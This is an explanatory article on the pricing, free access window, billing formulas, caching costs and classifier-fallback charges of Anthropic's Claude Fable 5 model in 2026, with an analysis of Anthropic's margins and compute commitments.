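# Claude Fable 5 pricing, free access window and cloud availability

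## What did Anthropic put on sale in June 2026, and on what terms?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a large language model, on June 9, 2026. Software developers and many businesses paid $10 per million tokens of text they sent to the model and $50 per million tokens it produced. That was double the price of Claude Opus 4.8, until then the most capable model Anthropic sold to the general public. Existing paid Claude subscribers were to get Fable 5 for two weeks at no extra charge and pay for it separately afterwards. A government order interrupted this arrangement after three days, and Anthropic changed its plans in July. The current model, Fable 5.2, costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output.

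### Paying by the token and paying by the month

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. It may be a short word, part of a longer one or a single character. Anthropic's price list for developers, *Pricing*, equates one token to about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word, while Anthropic's *Glossary* gives 3.5 characters. By the *Pricing* figure, a million tokens is about 750,000 words, or roughly eight novels of ordinary length.

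A million tokens covers less text with recent models. Beginning with Opus 4.7, Anthropic changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and it warns on its price list that the new one may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text. At that upper bound, a million tokens covers about 555,000 words instead of 750,000. *Claude API Pricing 2026*, a guide from the software company MetaCTO, uses the lower figure for all the newer models, but the number for most texts probably lies between the two. Comparing the list prices of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is fair, since both models came after the change. Against Opus 4.6 or anything older, list prices understate how much more a page of text costs on Fable 5.

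Developers reach the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send it requests and receive answers. Anthropic charges for the tokens in both the request and the output. Suppose a company sends in a 10,000-token contract and the model writes 2,000 tokens, including its reasoning before the answer. At Fable 5's list price, the published rate before discounts and surcharges, the input costs ten cents and the output another ten. Opus 4.8 would cost ten cents in total if it used the same number of tokens.

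A subscriber instead pays a flat monthly fee for the Claude apps, and Anthropic caps their use over five hours and over a week. Anthropic notes under its table of plans that how soon someone reaches a cap depends on the model, the length of the chats and the size of the files. Anthropic's beginners' lesson *Tokens and embeddings* explains that tokens account for both the size of an API bill and how quickly a user reaches a limit.

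The two arrangements differ in who pays for heavy use. On the API, the bill rises in proportion to the work done. A subscriber pays the same fee for light or heavy use until they reach the limit, when they have to wait for it to reset or buy usage credits, which are prepaid and spent at API prices. A hundred requests like the one about the contract would cost $20 on the API, as much as a month of the cheapest paid plan. Flat fees therefore suit the seller only while most subscribers use a small part of what they have paid for. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* argues that sellers could no longer rely on this by the spring of 2026 because of agents, which are programs in which a model works through a long task by itself. Agents can use far more tokens than a person typing questions.

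### The plans in June 2026

| Plan | Price per month | What the fee bought |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Occasional use |
| Pro | $20, or $200 for a year | Regular use |
| Max 5x | $100 | Five times the usage of Pro |
| Max 20x | $200 | Twenty times the usage of Pro |
| Team, standard seat | $25 per member, or $20 with annual billing | An allowance for each member |
| Team, premium seat | $125 per member, or $100 with annual billing | A much larger allowance for each member |
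| Enterprise, seat-based | $40 (standard) or $200 (premium) per user | An allowance for each user |
| Enterprise, usage-based | $10 or $20 per user, plus all tokens at API prices | Access only |

The prices for individuals are those Anthropic published in mid-May in *Choosing a Claude plan*. Anthropic's *How much does the Max plan cost?* explains "5x" and "20x". A third-party table dated June 2026, in Zenken's *Claude Pricing Guide*, lists the same prices for individuals and confirms the Team prices for that month. The Team prices had apparently not changed by November, based on Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?*.

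The Enterprise figures are less firm, because Zenken's table lists only "contact sales" for that plan and the dollar amounts above are Forrester's. There were also two kinds of Enterprise contract. Under the older, seat-based kind, a company paid a flat fee for each user that included a usage allowance, much as on the Team plan. In May 2026 Anthropic announced a replacement in which the seat fee covers only access. Forrester put that fee at $10 a month for staff who only chat and $20 for technical staff who also use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic has since merged the two seat types into one. According to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, the company charges for all tokens separately at standard API rates and moves the remaining seat-based customers to the new contract when they renew. On June 9, seat-based customers therefore got Fable 5 at no extra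 charge, while those on the new contract paid for it from the first request.

### One model under two names

Anthropic sells its models in tiers. In June 2026, the smallest, Haiku, cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Sonnet cost $3 and $15, and Opus cost $5 and $25. Anthropic calls the tier above Opus "Mythos-class". The public first heard of it in March through a data leak that Fortune reported, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026).

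The first model of the tier, Claude Mythos Preview, followed on April 7, the date of Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The model was so good at finding flaws in software that Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for companies and organisations that defend widely used software. Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase were among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations had access. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* gives the price as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, though Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to cover participants' use.

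On June 9 Anthropic released the next model of the tier in two versions. Fable 5 was available to all paying customers, while Mythos 5 was limited to vetted users, at first the Glasswing partners. In its launch post Anthropic described them as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5, and set the same price for both. It expected Mythos 5 to be about as good as Mythos Preview or somewhat better. Outside the subjects the safeguards cover, Fable 5 buyers therefore got roughly the capability of Mythos Preview, which had been listed for Glasswing partners since April at two and a half times the price.

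Fable 5's safeguards use classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check traffic for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation (using one model's answers to train a rival). When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic preferred this fallback to an outright refusal because it considered Opus 4.8 a capable model in its own right.

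In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without any fallback. That figure is an average over all users, and fallbacks were much more common in biology and chemistry, where Anthropic at launch sent most requests, including harmless ones, to the weaker Opus 4.8. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Dianne Penn, who runs product management for research at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and acknowledged that some legitimate scientific and security work could end up with the weaker model.

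### The terms of June 9

Anthropic offered the model for long and difficult jobs, and Penn advised customers to give it their hardest work. The company expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict", so it made the model fully available through the API immediately and through subscriptions in stages.

| Term | What Anthropic announced |
|---|---|
| List price | $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike |
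| At no extra cost, June 9 through June 22 | Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans |
| At list price from June 9 | The Claude API and usage-based Enterprise plans |
| No access | The Free plan |
| From June 23 | Fable 5 leaves the subscription plans, and subscribers need usage credits to go on using it |
| Later | A longer free window if capacity allows; a return to the plans once there is enough capacity, with no date |
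| Sales channels | Claude API, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI, Microsoft Foundry |
| Data | Anthropic keeps prompts and responses for 30 days for safety monitoring, whatever the channel |

The launch post said little about sales channels beyond stating that Fable 5 was available everywhere. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 pricing*, a price guide from the same month, gives the full list, which is consistent with Anthropic's later promise to "re-enable" the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. The guide also reports that the Claude phone app already listed Fable 5 with the label "Included until June 22."

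For 14 days, subscribers paying $20, $100 or $200 a month could use Fable 5 at no extra charge, within the limits of their plans. "Included" describes this more accurately than "free", because people without a subscription could not take up the offer. Someone who took out a Pro subscription on June 9 just to try Fable 5 paid $20 for it. The Free plan never included the model. Anthropic left that plan off the list in June, and its November table of plans still has "No" for Fable under Free. API customers paid from the first day, although the small testing credit that Anthropic gives every new API user came close to an exception.

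### Dates from April to November 2026

- **April 7:** Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for Project Glasswing partners, at $25 and $125 per million tokens.
- **June 9:** Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go on sale at $10 and $50, and the free window opens for paying subscribers.
- **June 12:** The US government forbids access to both models by foreign nationals. The order arrives at 5:21 pm Eastern time, by the account in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic shuts off both models for all customers.
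- **June 22:** The free window reaches its planned last day with Fable 5 still unavailable.
- **June 30:** The government has lifted the controls, and Anthropic announces the model's return in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).
- **July 1:** Fable 5 comes back. Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise subscribers may spend up to half of their weekly usage limit on it through July 7, with usage credits to follow.
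- **September 1:** Fable 5.1 appears at the same $10 and $50. Anthropic cuts the price of cache reads, the re-use of input it has already stored, by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).
- **November:** Fable 5.2 replaces it at $8 and $40, the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

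## How does $10 and $50 per million tokens turn into a bill?

Fable 5's list price was $10 per million tokens of new input and $50 per million tokens of output. In a long job, most of what a program sends to the model is text it has sent before, and Anthropic charges separately for storing that text and reading it back. Customers who can wait for their answers pay half price, and those who want the computing done in the United States pay 10% more.

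### The price list

Fable 5 costs exactly twice as much as Opus 4.8 for every item priced for both models in Anthropic's June 2026 price list.

| Dollars per million tokens | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Input, first reading | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| Cache write, lasting five minutes | 12.50 | 6.25 |
| Cache write, lasting one hour | 20.00 | 10.00 |
| Cache read | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Output | 50.00 | 25.00 |
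| Batch input | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| Batch output | 25.00 | 12.50 |
| US-only input (1.1 times) | 11.00 | 5.50 |
| US-only output (1.1 times) | 55.00 | 27.50 |
| Surcharge for long inputs, up to 1 million tokens | None | None |

The cache lines apply when a request begins with the same text as a recent one, which lets Anthropic reuse its earlier processing of that text. The text costs 1.25 times the input price when it is first stored for five minutes, or twice the input price when it is stored for an hour. Each later read of the stored copy costs a tenth of the input price.

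If a company's staff ask Fable 5 a series of questions about a 100,000-token manual, the manual costs $1 per question without caching. With the five-minute cache, it costs $1.25 for the first question and $0.10 for each one after that, so caching is cheaper from the second question ($1.35 against $2). The one-hour cache costs $2 for the first question and becomes cheaper than no caching at the third ($2.20 against $3). It is useful when people take breaks. If the staff ask five questions, stop for 20 minutes and ask five more, the five-minute cache expires and the company has to pay the $1.25 again. The manual then costs a total of $3.30, compared with $2.90 with the one-hour cache and $10 without caching.

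*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of what coding agents cost, explains that output is the most expensive because the model has to generate it one token at a time, and cached input is the cheapest because the provider has already done most of the computation. The model still has to read the stored text for every new token it writes, as Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues point out in *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026).

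Batch processing lets customers submit a large number of requests and collect the answers later. A request of 900,000 tokens has the same price per token as one of 9,000 (last line of the table), so a long document of that size costs $9 for Fable 5 to read the first time and 90 cents from the cache.

The caching, batch and US-only multipliers combine, so a cache read in a batch job on Fable 5 costs 50 cents per million tokens, or 55 cents with US-only processing. Anthropic's rate card from around September lists such combinations for Mythos 5.1, which kept Fable 5's prices for everything except cache reads. On that card, five-minute cache writes in a batch cost $6.25 per million tokens, and US-only batch input costs $5.50. The 1.1 multiplier for US-only processing applies to Anthropic's own API and Claude Platform on AWS, while Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI have their own regional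 premiums. Large customers can negotiate volume discounts case by case.

Opus 4.8 had a "fast mode" with quicker output, which Fable 5 lacked at launch. Fast mode cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, the same as Fable 5 at normal speed, so developers could choose a faster model or a more capable one for the same price. Customers could not combine fast mode with batch processing.

Web search costs $10 per thousand searches, plus the input tokens for the results. Fetching a page has no separate fee, but its text is billed as input. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens, which costs 2.5 cents on Fable 5, and that a research paper in PDF form is about 125,000 tokens, which costs $1.25.

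### The formula, and one job worked in full

With each answer the API returns a usage record that counts the tokens of each kind. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026), a paper on the costs of coding agents, sorts them into uncached input, cache creation, cache reads and output. With all counts in millions of tokens, the bill for Fable 5 in dollars is:

**Cost = m × (10 F + 12.5 W₅ + 20 W₆₀ + 1 R + 50 O) + tool fees**

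- **F** is fresh input that the customer does not store.
- **W₅** and **W₆₀** are input written to the five-minute and the one-hour cache.
- **R** is input read from the cache.
- **O** is output, including the model's reasoning.
- **m** is 1 for an ordinary request, 0.5 in a batch, 1.1 for US-only processing and 0.55 for both together.

For Opus 4.8, every number inside the brackets is half as large, so Fable 5 costs exactly twice as much for the same tokens, whatever the mix. If a customer's token bill doesn't exactly double after switching to Fable 5, the two models must have used different numbers of tokens.

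An agent working through a large programming job might read 2 million tokens of fresh input and 18 million from the cache, and write 300,000 tokens. On Fable 5, the fresh input costs $20, the cached input $18 and the output $15, for a total of $53. The same job costs $26.50 on Opus 4.8.

| The same job under different terms | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input at the plain input price | $53.00 | $26.50 |
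| Fresh input also written to the five-minute cache | $58.00 | $29.00 |
| Fresh input also written to the one-hour cache | $73.00 | $36.50 |
| Plain input price, US-only processing | $58.30 | $29.15 |
| No caching at all | $215.00 | $107.50 |

Of these, $58 is probably closest to what a real agent would have cost. The $53 figure assumes that storing the text the agent reads back was already billed to someone else or to an earlier job. In practice, an agent stores nearly everything it takes in because it rereads all of it a moment later.

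The table leaves out batch processing, which would halve the $53 cost, because a batch sends its requests together and an agent needs the answer to each request before it can send the next. Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent for the customer, has no batch discount for much the same reason. It charges the usual token rates plus eight cents for every hour the agent is running.

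### Why agents mostly pay for re-reading

A language model retains no information between requests. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that Claude Code therefore resends the entire conversation at every step: the instructions, the project notes, every earlier message, every file the model has opened and the new message. Everything before the new message matches the previous request, so the API can read it from the cache.

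Doubling the length of a conversation roughly quadruples the amount of re-reading. If each step adds 10,000 tokens, counting user input, files and the model's own answers, the model re-reads 10,000 tokens at the second step, 20,000 at the third and 390,000 at the fortieth. After n steps, it has taken in 10,000 × n new tokens and re-read 10,000 × n(n − 1)/2 old ones.

| Steps in one conversation | New input | Cost of storing it on Fable 5 | Re-read input | Cost of re-reading | Re-read share of input |
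|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2M | $2.50 | 1.9M | $1.90 | 90% |
| 40 | 0.4M | $5.00 | 7.8M | $7.80 | 95% |
| 80 | 0.8M | $10.00 | 31.6M | $31.60 | 98% |

Ten 20-step conversations use 2 million new tokens and 19 million re-read tokens, close to the job in the worked example. The table also shows that starting a new conversation for each unrelated task saves money. Re-reading costs $3.80 for two 20-step conversations and $7.80 for one 40-step conversation.

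Measurements of real use fit this arithmetic well. Vartziotis and colleagues recorded one engineer's work in Claude Code from June 9 to August 18, 2026, which used almost a billion tokens in 42 sessions. The model read about 70,000 tokens of cached text per step at the start of a session and 372,000 at the end. The engineer used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but not Fable, so the costs below are hypothetical and apply Fable 5's launch prices, with five-minute caching, to the same token counts.

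| Kind of token | Share of all tokens | Cost at Fable 5 prices | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 94.75% | $940 | 54% |
| Cache writes | 4.87% | $604 | 35% |
| Output | 0.36% | $181 | 10% |
| Uncached input | 0.02% | $2 | Under 1% |

The total is about $1,727, compared with about $10,070 without caching. Cache reads, at $1 per million tokens, make up more than half of the bill. Output at $50 makes up only a tenth, and input at $10 adds very little. Anthropic cut the cache read price to 25 cents with Fable 5.1.

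This is one engineer at one company, and people who ask short questions or want long reports will have a very different mix. Other studies of coding agents found much the same, though. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which tested agents on bugs that need changes in several places at once, cache reads made up 96% of Claude Code's input. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of one company, found that the average request from Claude Code to Opus contained about 480,000 input tokens. On Fable 5, that input would cost 48 cents per request from the cache and $4.80 without it. The study's cost model estimated that caching saved 88.6%, just short of the 90% it would save if every token came from the cache.

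The saving disappears whenever the cache breaks. The text has to match the cached version exactly from the first word, so a change near the beginning forces the API to process everything after it again. Each model also has its own cache, and on Fable 5 so does each effort setting. Re-reading a 300,000-token conversation normally costs 30 cents per step. If the customer switches model or effort setting, or pauses for longer than the cache lasts, the next step costs $3.75 because the customer pays to store the whole conversation again.

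Anthropic charges for all of this whether or not the agent succeeds. In the *Beyond Accuracy* tests, Claude Code's failed repairs used more than twice as many cache-read tokens as its successful ones. The cost of a finished job is therefore the whole bill, failures included, divided by the number of successes.

### How much the model writes

Customers can partly control the amount of output with a setting called effort, which has five levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max). Fable 5 uses high by default. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the setting affects everything the model writes, including its answer, tool calls and reasoning. It guides the model but doesn't cap its output, so nobody can calculate in advance what a given level will cost.

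Higher effort can raise the bill by increasing both the output and the number of tool calls. If the agent in the worked example wrote twice as much, its output would cost $30 instead of $15 and the job $68 instead of $53. At lower effort, the model makes fewer and shorter tool calls. The results of each call normally go back to the model with the whole conversation, so fewer calls should also mean less repeated input.

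The only firm limit is a cap on output that the developer sets for each request, which covers both reasoning and the answer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* lists the maximum cap as 128,000 tokens, so the output of one request can cost at most $6.40.

Switching from Opus 4.8 can more than double the cost of a request because of reasoning. Opus 4.8 reasons before answering only if the developer asks for it. Fable 5 may reason before any answer, and developers can't turn this off. Anthropic warns in its migration guide that customers pay for reasoning as output even when the API does not show it to them. A request with 10,000 tokens of input and a 1,000-token answer costs 7.5 cents on Opus 4.8 without reasoning. If Fable 5 reasons for 2,000 tokens first, the same request costs 25 cents, more than three times as much.

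The difference may be smaller for hard programming work. Anthropic advised developers to run Opus 4.8 at xhigh for this work but to start at high with Fable 5, and said that Fable 5's lower settings often outperformed earlier models at xhigh. Customers who followed this advice could have ended up with less output per task, but they would have had to test it on their own work to find out.

### The same text in more tokens

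Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 share the tokenizer introduced with Opus 4.7, so its higher token counts matter only to customers moving from a model older than Opus 4.7. Anthropic's migration guide puts the increase for those customers at roughly 30%, depending on the content.

Text that came to a million input tokens on Opus 4.6 cost $5. On Fable 5, the same text comes to about 1.3 million tokens and costs about $13, which is 2.6 times as much, although the price per token is only twice as high. The same text cost $3 on Sonnet 4.6, so Fable 5 costs 4.3 times as much, although its price per token is 3.3 times as high. The same answer also takes more tokens to write, which raises the cost of output. Anthropic offers a way to count the tokens in a request before sending it, and advised customers to measure their costs again on their own work.

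### What a customer pays when the fallback fires

The fallback to Opus 4.8 was automatic in the Claude apps, but API customers had to ask for it in each request. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), Anthropic's guide for developers, says that no setting turns it on for a whole account. Without the fallback, the customer got only a refusal.

The basic rule is that each model's tokens are billed at that model's price. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that, at launch, if the classifier stopped a request before Fable 5 had written anything, the customer paid nothing for Fable 5 and paid only for the answer from Opus 4.8. The developers' guide includes a sample record of such a case, with 412 input tokens and 264 output tokens on Opus 4.8. Those tokens would cost 0.87 cents, compared with 1.73 cents for the same number on Fable 5.

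Opus 4.8 cannot use Fable 5's cache, so after a switch from Fable 5 the customer would normally pay to cache the whole conversation again. Anthropic instead bills the part already cached with Fable 5 as a cache read, at a tenth of Opus 4.8's normal input price, and gives no discount on new text. AWS describes the credit on Bedrock similarly, saying that the customer pays for the new tokens but not for caching the conversation again.

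In this example, the conversation has 200,000 cached tokens, the new message has 2,000 and the answer has 1,000. If the classifier intervenes midway, Fable 5 has already written 400 tokens.

| What happens, under the June rules | Fable 5 charge | Opus 4.8 charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 answers normally | 27.0¢ | None | 27.0¢ |
| Blocked before any output, with the credit | None | 13.5¢ | 13.5¢ |
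| Blocked before any output, without the credit | None | 128.5¢ | 128.5¢ |
| Blocked midway, answer streamed | 24.0¢ | 12.7¢ | 36.7¢ |
| Blocked midway, answer not streamed | 24.0¢ | 13.5¢ | 37.5¢ |

If a request is blocked before Fable 5 writes anything, it costs half as much, because the cheaper Opus 4.8 answers it. If the block comes midway, the request costs more than if Fable 5 had finished it, because both models have to process the conversation. When the developer streams the answer, showing it as it is written, Opus 4.8 continues from where Fable 5 stopped. Otherwise the API discards the 400 tokens Fable 5 wrote and Opus 4.8 starts again, but the customer still pays for the discarded tokens.

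The third line of the table shows how much the credit is worth. Customers got it automatically if they let Anthropic's servers handle the fallback or used the ready-made code in Anthropic's programming kits. Customers who wrote their own fallback had to claim the credit by the procedure in Anthropic's *Fallback credit*. The refusal came with a code, which the developer had to send back within five minutes with exactly the same prompt. Customers could not claim the credit with codes from batch jobs, and they had to collect the refused batch requests and send them to another model themselves.

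Developers who track their own spending could easily get these cases wrong, because the main token count in the API's response covers only the model that gave the final answer. The charge for a half-finished attempt by Fable 5 appears in a separate list of attempts, so a program that reads only the main count would miss 24 of the 37 cents in the example.

After a fallback, the API could also send later requests in the same conversation straight to Opus 4.8 for about an hour, so customers would not keep paying for attempts that were bound to fail. At launch, it did this only for non-streamed answers.

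Anthropic no longer makes every refusal before output free. Under a later version of its *Refusals and fallback*, customers pay for the input when one of three classifiers stops the request: those for biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose these categories because it had measured few false alarms in them as of September 2026. Cybersecurity refusals remain free. In the example above, the new rule would raise the cost of a biology request blocked before any output from 13.5 to 35.5 cents at Fable 5's launch prices. If the classifier flags a biologist's harmless question by mistake, the biologist now pays more for the weaker model's answer than Fable 5's own answer would have cost.

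## Why did Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8?

Anthropic has not published Fable 5's size or running cost, so outsiders can't say exactly how much of the doubled price reflects higher costs. Higher costs alone probably don't explain the doubling. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on running its models for every dollar customers paid. At that rate, even if Fable 5 cost twice as much to run as Opus 4.8, Anthropic could have sold it at the same price and still made a good profit. A shortage of chips and large customers' willingness to pay for the best model on sale are more likely reasons for most of the increase.

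### What Anthropic said about the price

Anthropic gave no reason for charging twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8. In its launch post, it compared Fable 5's price only with that of Mythos Preview, calling it "less than half the price". Limited capacity came up only in connection with subscriptions. According to Willison (2026), the company wanted a better idea of demand and of its available computing power before committing to keep the model cheap for subscribers. This explains the limits on subscriptions, but not why the API price was twice that of Opus 4.8, since API customers paid for every token.

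On June 12, Davies (2026) reported in the Euronews article *Is Anthropic's Fable 5 worth the price?* that Fable needs more computing power and more tokens because it can take on more complex tasks. Davies attributed this explanation for the price to Anthropic, but without a quotation or a named speaker. Anthropic may have told Euronews this, or Davies may have been summarizing the launch post, in which Anthropic described a model that works by itself for longer than its predecessors.

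### Three claims about compute

Between them, the Euronews article and the launch post contain three claims that are easy to run together.

| Claim | What it would explain |
|---|---|
| Each Fable 5 token costs more to produce | A higher price per token |
| Each task uses more tokens | A higher bill per task at any price, and more strain on flat-fee plans |
| Anthropic had too few chips to serve everyone | Usage limits, or a higher price until more chips arrive |

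Using more tokens per task cannot justify a higher price per token. Suppose Opus 4.8 writes 100,000 tokens for a task, which costs $2.50, and Fable 5 writes 200,000 for a harder one. At the Opus price, the customer would pay $5 for the harder task, so Anthropic's income would double along with its computing work. Doubling the price per token as well raises the bill to $10, which charges the customer twice for the same extra work.

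The extra tokens bring in no extra money on a flat-fee plan, so heavy use gave Anthropic a good reason to be careful about including Fable 5 in a $20 subscription.

It is also unclear whether Fable 5 used more tokens. Anthropic called it more token-efficient than earlier Claude models and cited FrontierCode, a programming test from the company Cognition, on which Fable 5 had the highest score of any leading model even at medium effort. Fable 5 could need fewer tokens for a given job but still use more overall if customers give it much bigger jobs.

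### What it costs to produce a token

A language model consists of billions of numbers called parameters. To write one token, the chips read all the parameters the model uses for that token and do roughly two arithmetic operations with each. A larger model therefore costs more per token. However, many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they are cheaper to run than their total size suggests.

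The cost also depends on how many customers share the chips. One pass through the parameters can produce the next token for many conversations at once, which engineers call batching. (The discounted batch processing on Anthropic's price list is separate.) For example, a hypothetical machine might cost $40 an hour and need a hundredth of a second for each pass. With one customer, it would produce 360,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of $111 per million. With 100 customers at once, it would produce up to 36 million, at as little as $1.11 per million. If the model had twice as many parameters, with everything else unchanged, each pass would take about twice as long and that $1.11 would rise to about $2.22.

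Long conversations limit batching. The chips keep working data for each conversation in memory, in proportion to its length, and reread it for every new token. One conversation of 300,000 tokens takes up as much memory as 30 conversations of 10,000, leaving room for fewer other customers. This is the only way harder tasks could raise the cost of each token as well as the number of tokens. Anthropic did not charge for it directly, since Fable 5 had no surcharge for long inputs, but it could have factored longer conversations into the general price.

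Hardware also affects cost. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and spent years building software that assigns work to them, partly to keep costs down. A token is also cheaper to produce on a busy machine than on a half-idle one, because Anthropic pays for the capacity either way.

Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Fable 5 in batch mode, where it could choose when to run the requests. Unless it sold batch output at a loss, producing those tokens cost it no more than that.

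### Why training is a separate expense

Training creates the model and takes a very large amount of computing before the first customer sends a request. Its cost does not change with sales, but Anthropic needs about twice the chip time to serve twice as many tokens.

The cost of serving a token sets its minimum price, because Anthropic loses money on every token it sells for less. Training costs have to be covered by the total profit from all tokens. A company can recover them with a high price and few sales or a low price and many, so an expensive training run doesn't require any particular price per token. Anthropic hasn't published what it spent on training Fable 5.

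Training models and serving them to users compete for the same chips, however. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison attributed the July plan change mainly to competition from OpenAI. He also wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free up chips for Fable 5's subscribers.

### What the company's accounts show

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus that US companies file before selling shares to the public. The company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving tokens to customers in those six months at $2.4 billion. That is 15% of revenue, which leaves the 85% margin in the headline of *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo). Kahn also reports that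 serving costs had grown 2.4 times and revenue 14 times since a year earlier, which implies that the margin was then about 12%.

Serving customers took up a small part of Anthropic's computing budget. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the half-year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Subtracting the $2.4 billion leaves at least $6.5 billion, most of which presumably went to research and training new models. Kahn puts research computing at $9.7 billion, but that exceeds the total for all computing, so it probably includes other research costs such as salaries.

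The 85% margin allows a rough test of whether Fable 5's price followed its serving cost. Opus 4.8 sold for $25 per million output tokens, so if it earned the average margin, those tokens cost Anthropic about $3.75 to produce. The next table shows what Anthropic would have earned on Fable 5 at different assumed serving costs.

| Fable 5's serving cost compared with Opus 4.8 | Cost per million output tokens | Margin at $25 | Margin at $50 |
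|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $3.75 | 85% | 93% |
| Twice as high | $7.50 | 70% | 85% |
| Four times as high | $15.00 | 40% | 70% |
| Seven times as high | $26.25 | Loss of 5% | 48% |

If Fable 5 cost twice as much to serve as Opus 4.8, doubling the price kept the margin at 85%. Anthropic may well have wanted that, since it pays for training out of the margin. But Fable 5 would then have cost only $3.75 more per million tokens to serve, while the price rose by $25. It would have had to cost nearly seven times as much to serve as Opus 4.8 before Anthropic lost money at the old price.

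The calculation depends on the assumption that Opus 4.8 had an average margin. The 85% covers every model and every kind of customer, including subscribers who pay a flat fee and large companies with discounts, so the margin on Opus sold at list price may have been higher or lower. The figure also mostly reflects Anthropic's business before Fable 5, which was on sale for only four days in that half-year before the suspension.

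Once all computing is included, Anthropic was far less profitable than an 85% margin suggests. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes what Anthropic calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by all spending on compute. It was about 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025, so the company spent more on compute than it took in. At the start of 2025, it spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The table below shows this spending through 2026. The third-quarter figures come from an amended filing of November 2, which *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) analyses, and some of the compute figures are calculated from growth rates in that article.

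| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | $1.40 | Loss of $1.7bn |
| April to June | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | $2.08 | Profit of $974m |
| July to September | $17.0bn | About $9.8bn | About $1.70 | Loss of $567m |

Anthropic set Fable 5's price during its first profitable quarter, when it was making a large profit on each token but had very little left after paying for research. A company in that position has good reason to keep its margin high on a new model, whatever the model costs to serve.

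### Too few chips

Anthropic was short of computing power in June 2026. Strauss and O'Reilly report that it typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it would have ordered capacity for that month between December 2024 and June 2025, when its revenue was less than $800 million a quarter. By the second quarter of 2026, quarterly revenue was almost 15 times what it had been a year earlier, and few companies would have ordered enough chips for that much growth.

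Anthropic tried to make up the difference with large and sometimes hurried deals.

| Supplier | Size of the commitment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn through 2029 | Nvidia chips, in a series of deals from May to October 2026 |
| Amazon | More than $100bn | Already public in June 2026 |
| Google Cloud | About $115bn | Named in the October filing |
| Broadcom | About $161bn | Five-year leases of systems with Google's TPU chips |

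The SpaceX figures come from Forlini, the Google and Broadcom figures from Parekh, and the Amazon figure from Augment's investor newsletter, *Anthropic's S-1*. Press totals for all of Anthropic's commitments range from $542 billion to about $800 billion, depending on which leases and options the writer counts.

The SpaceX deal best shows how urgently Anthropic needed chips around the time of the launch. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monthly payments to SpaceX were first set at $1.25 billion and are now expected to reach $3.1 billion. Even the lower amount is two thirds of what Anthropic spent per month on all its computing in the second quarter. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, which is unusual for Anthropic because it commits to most of its other suppliers for years.

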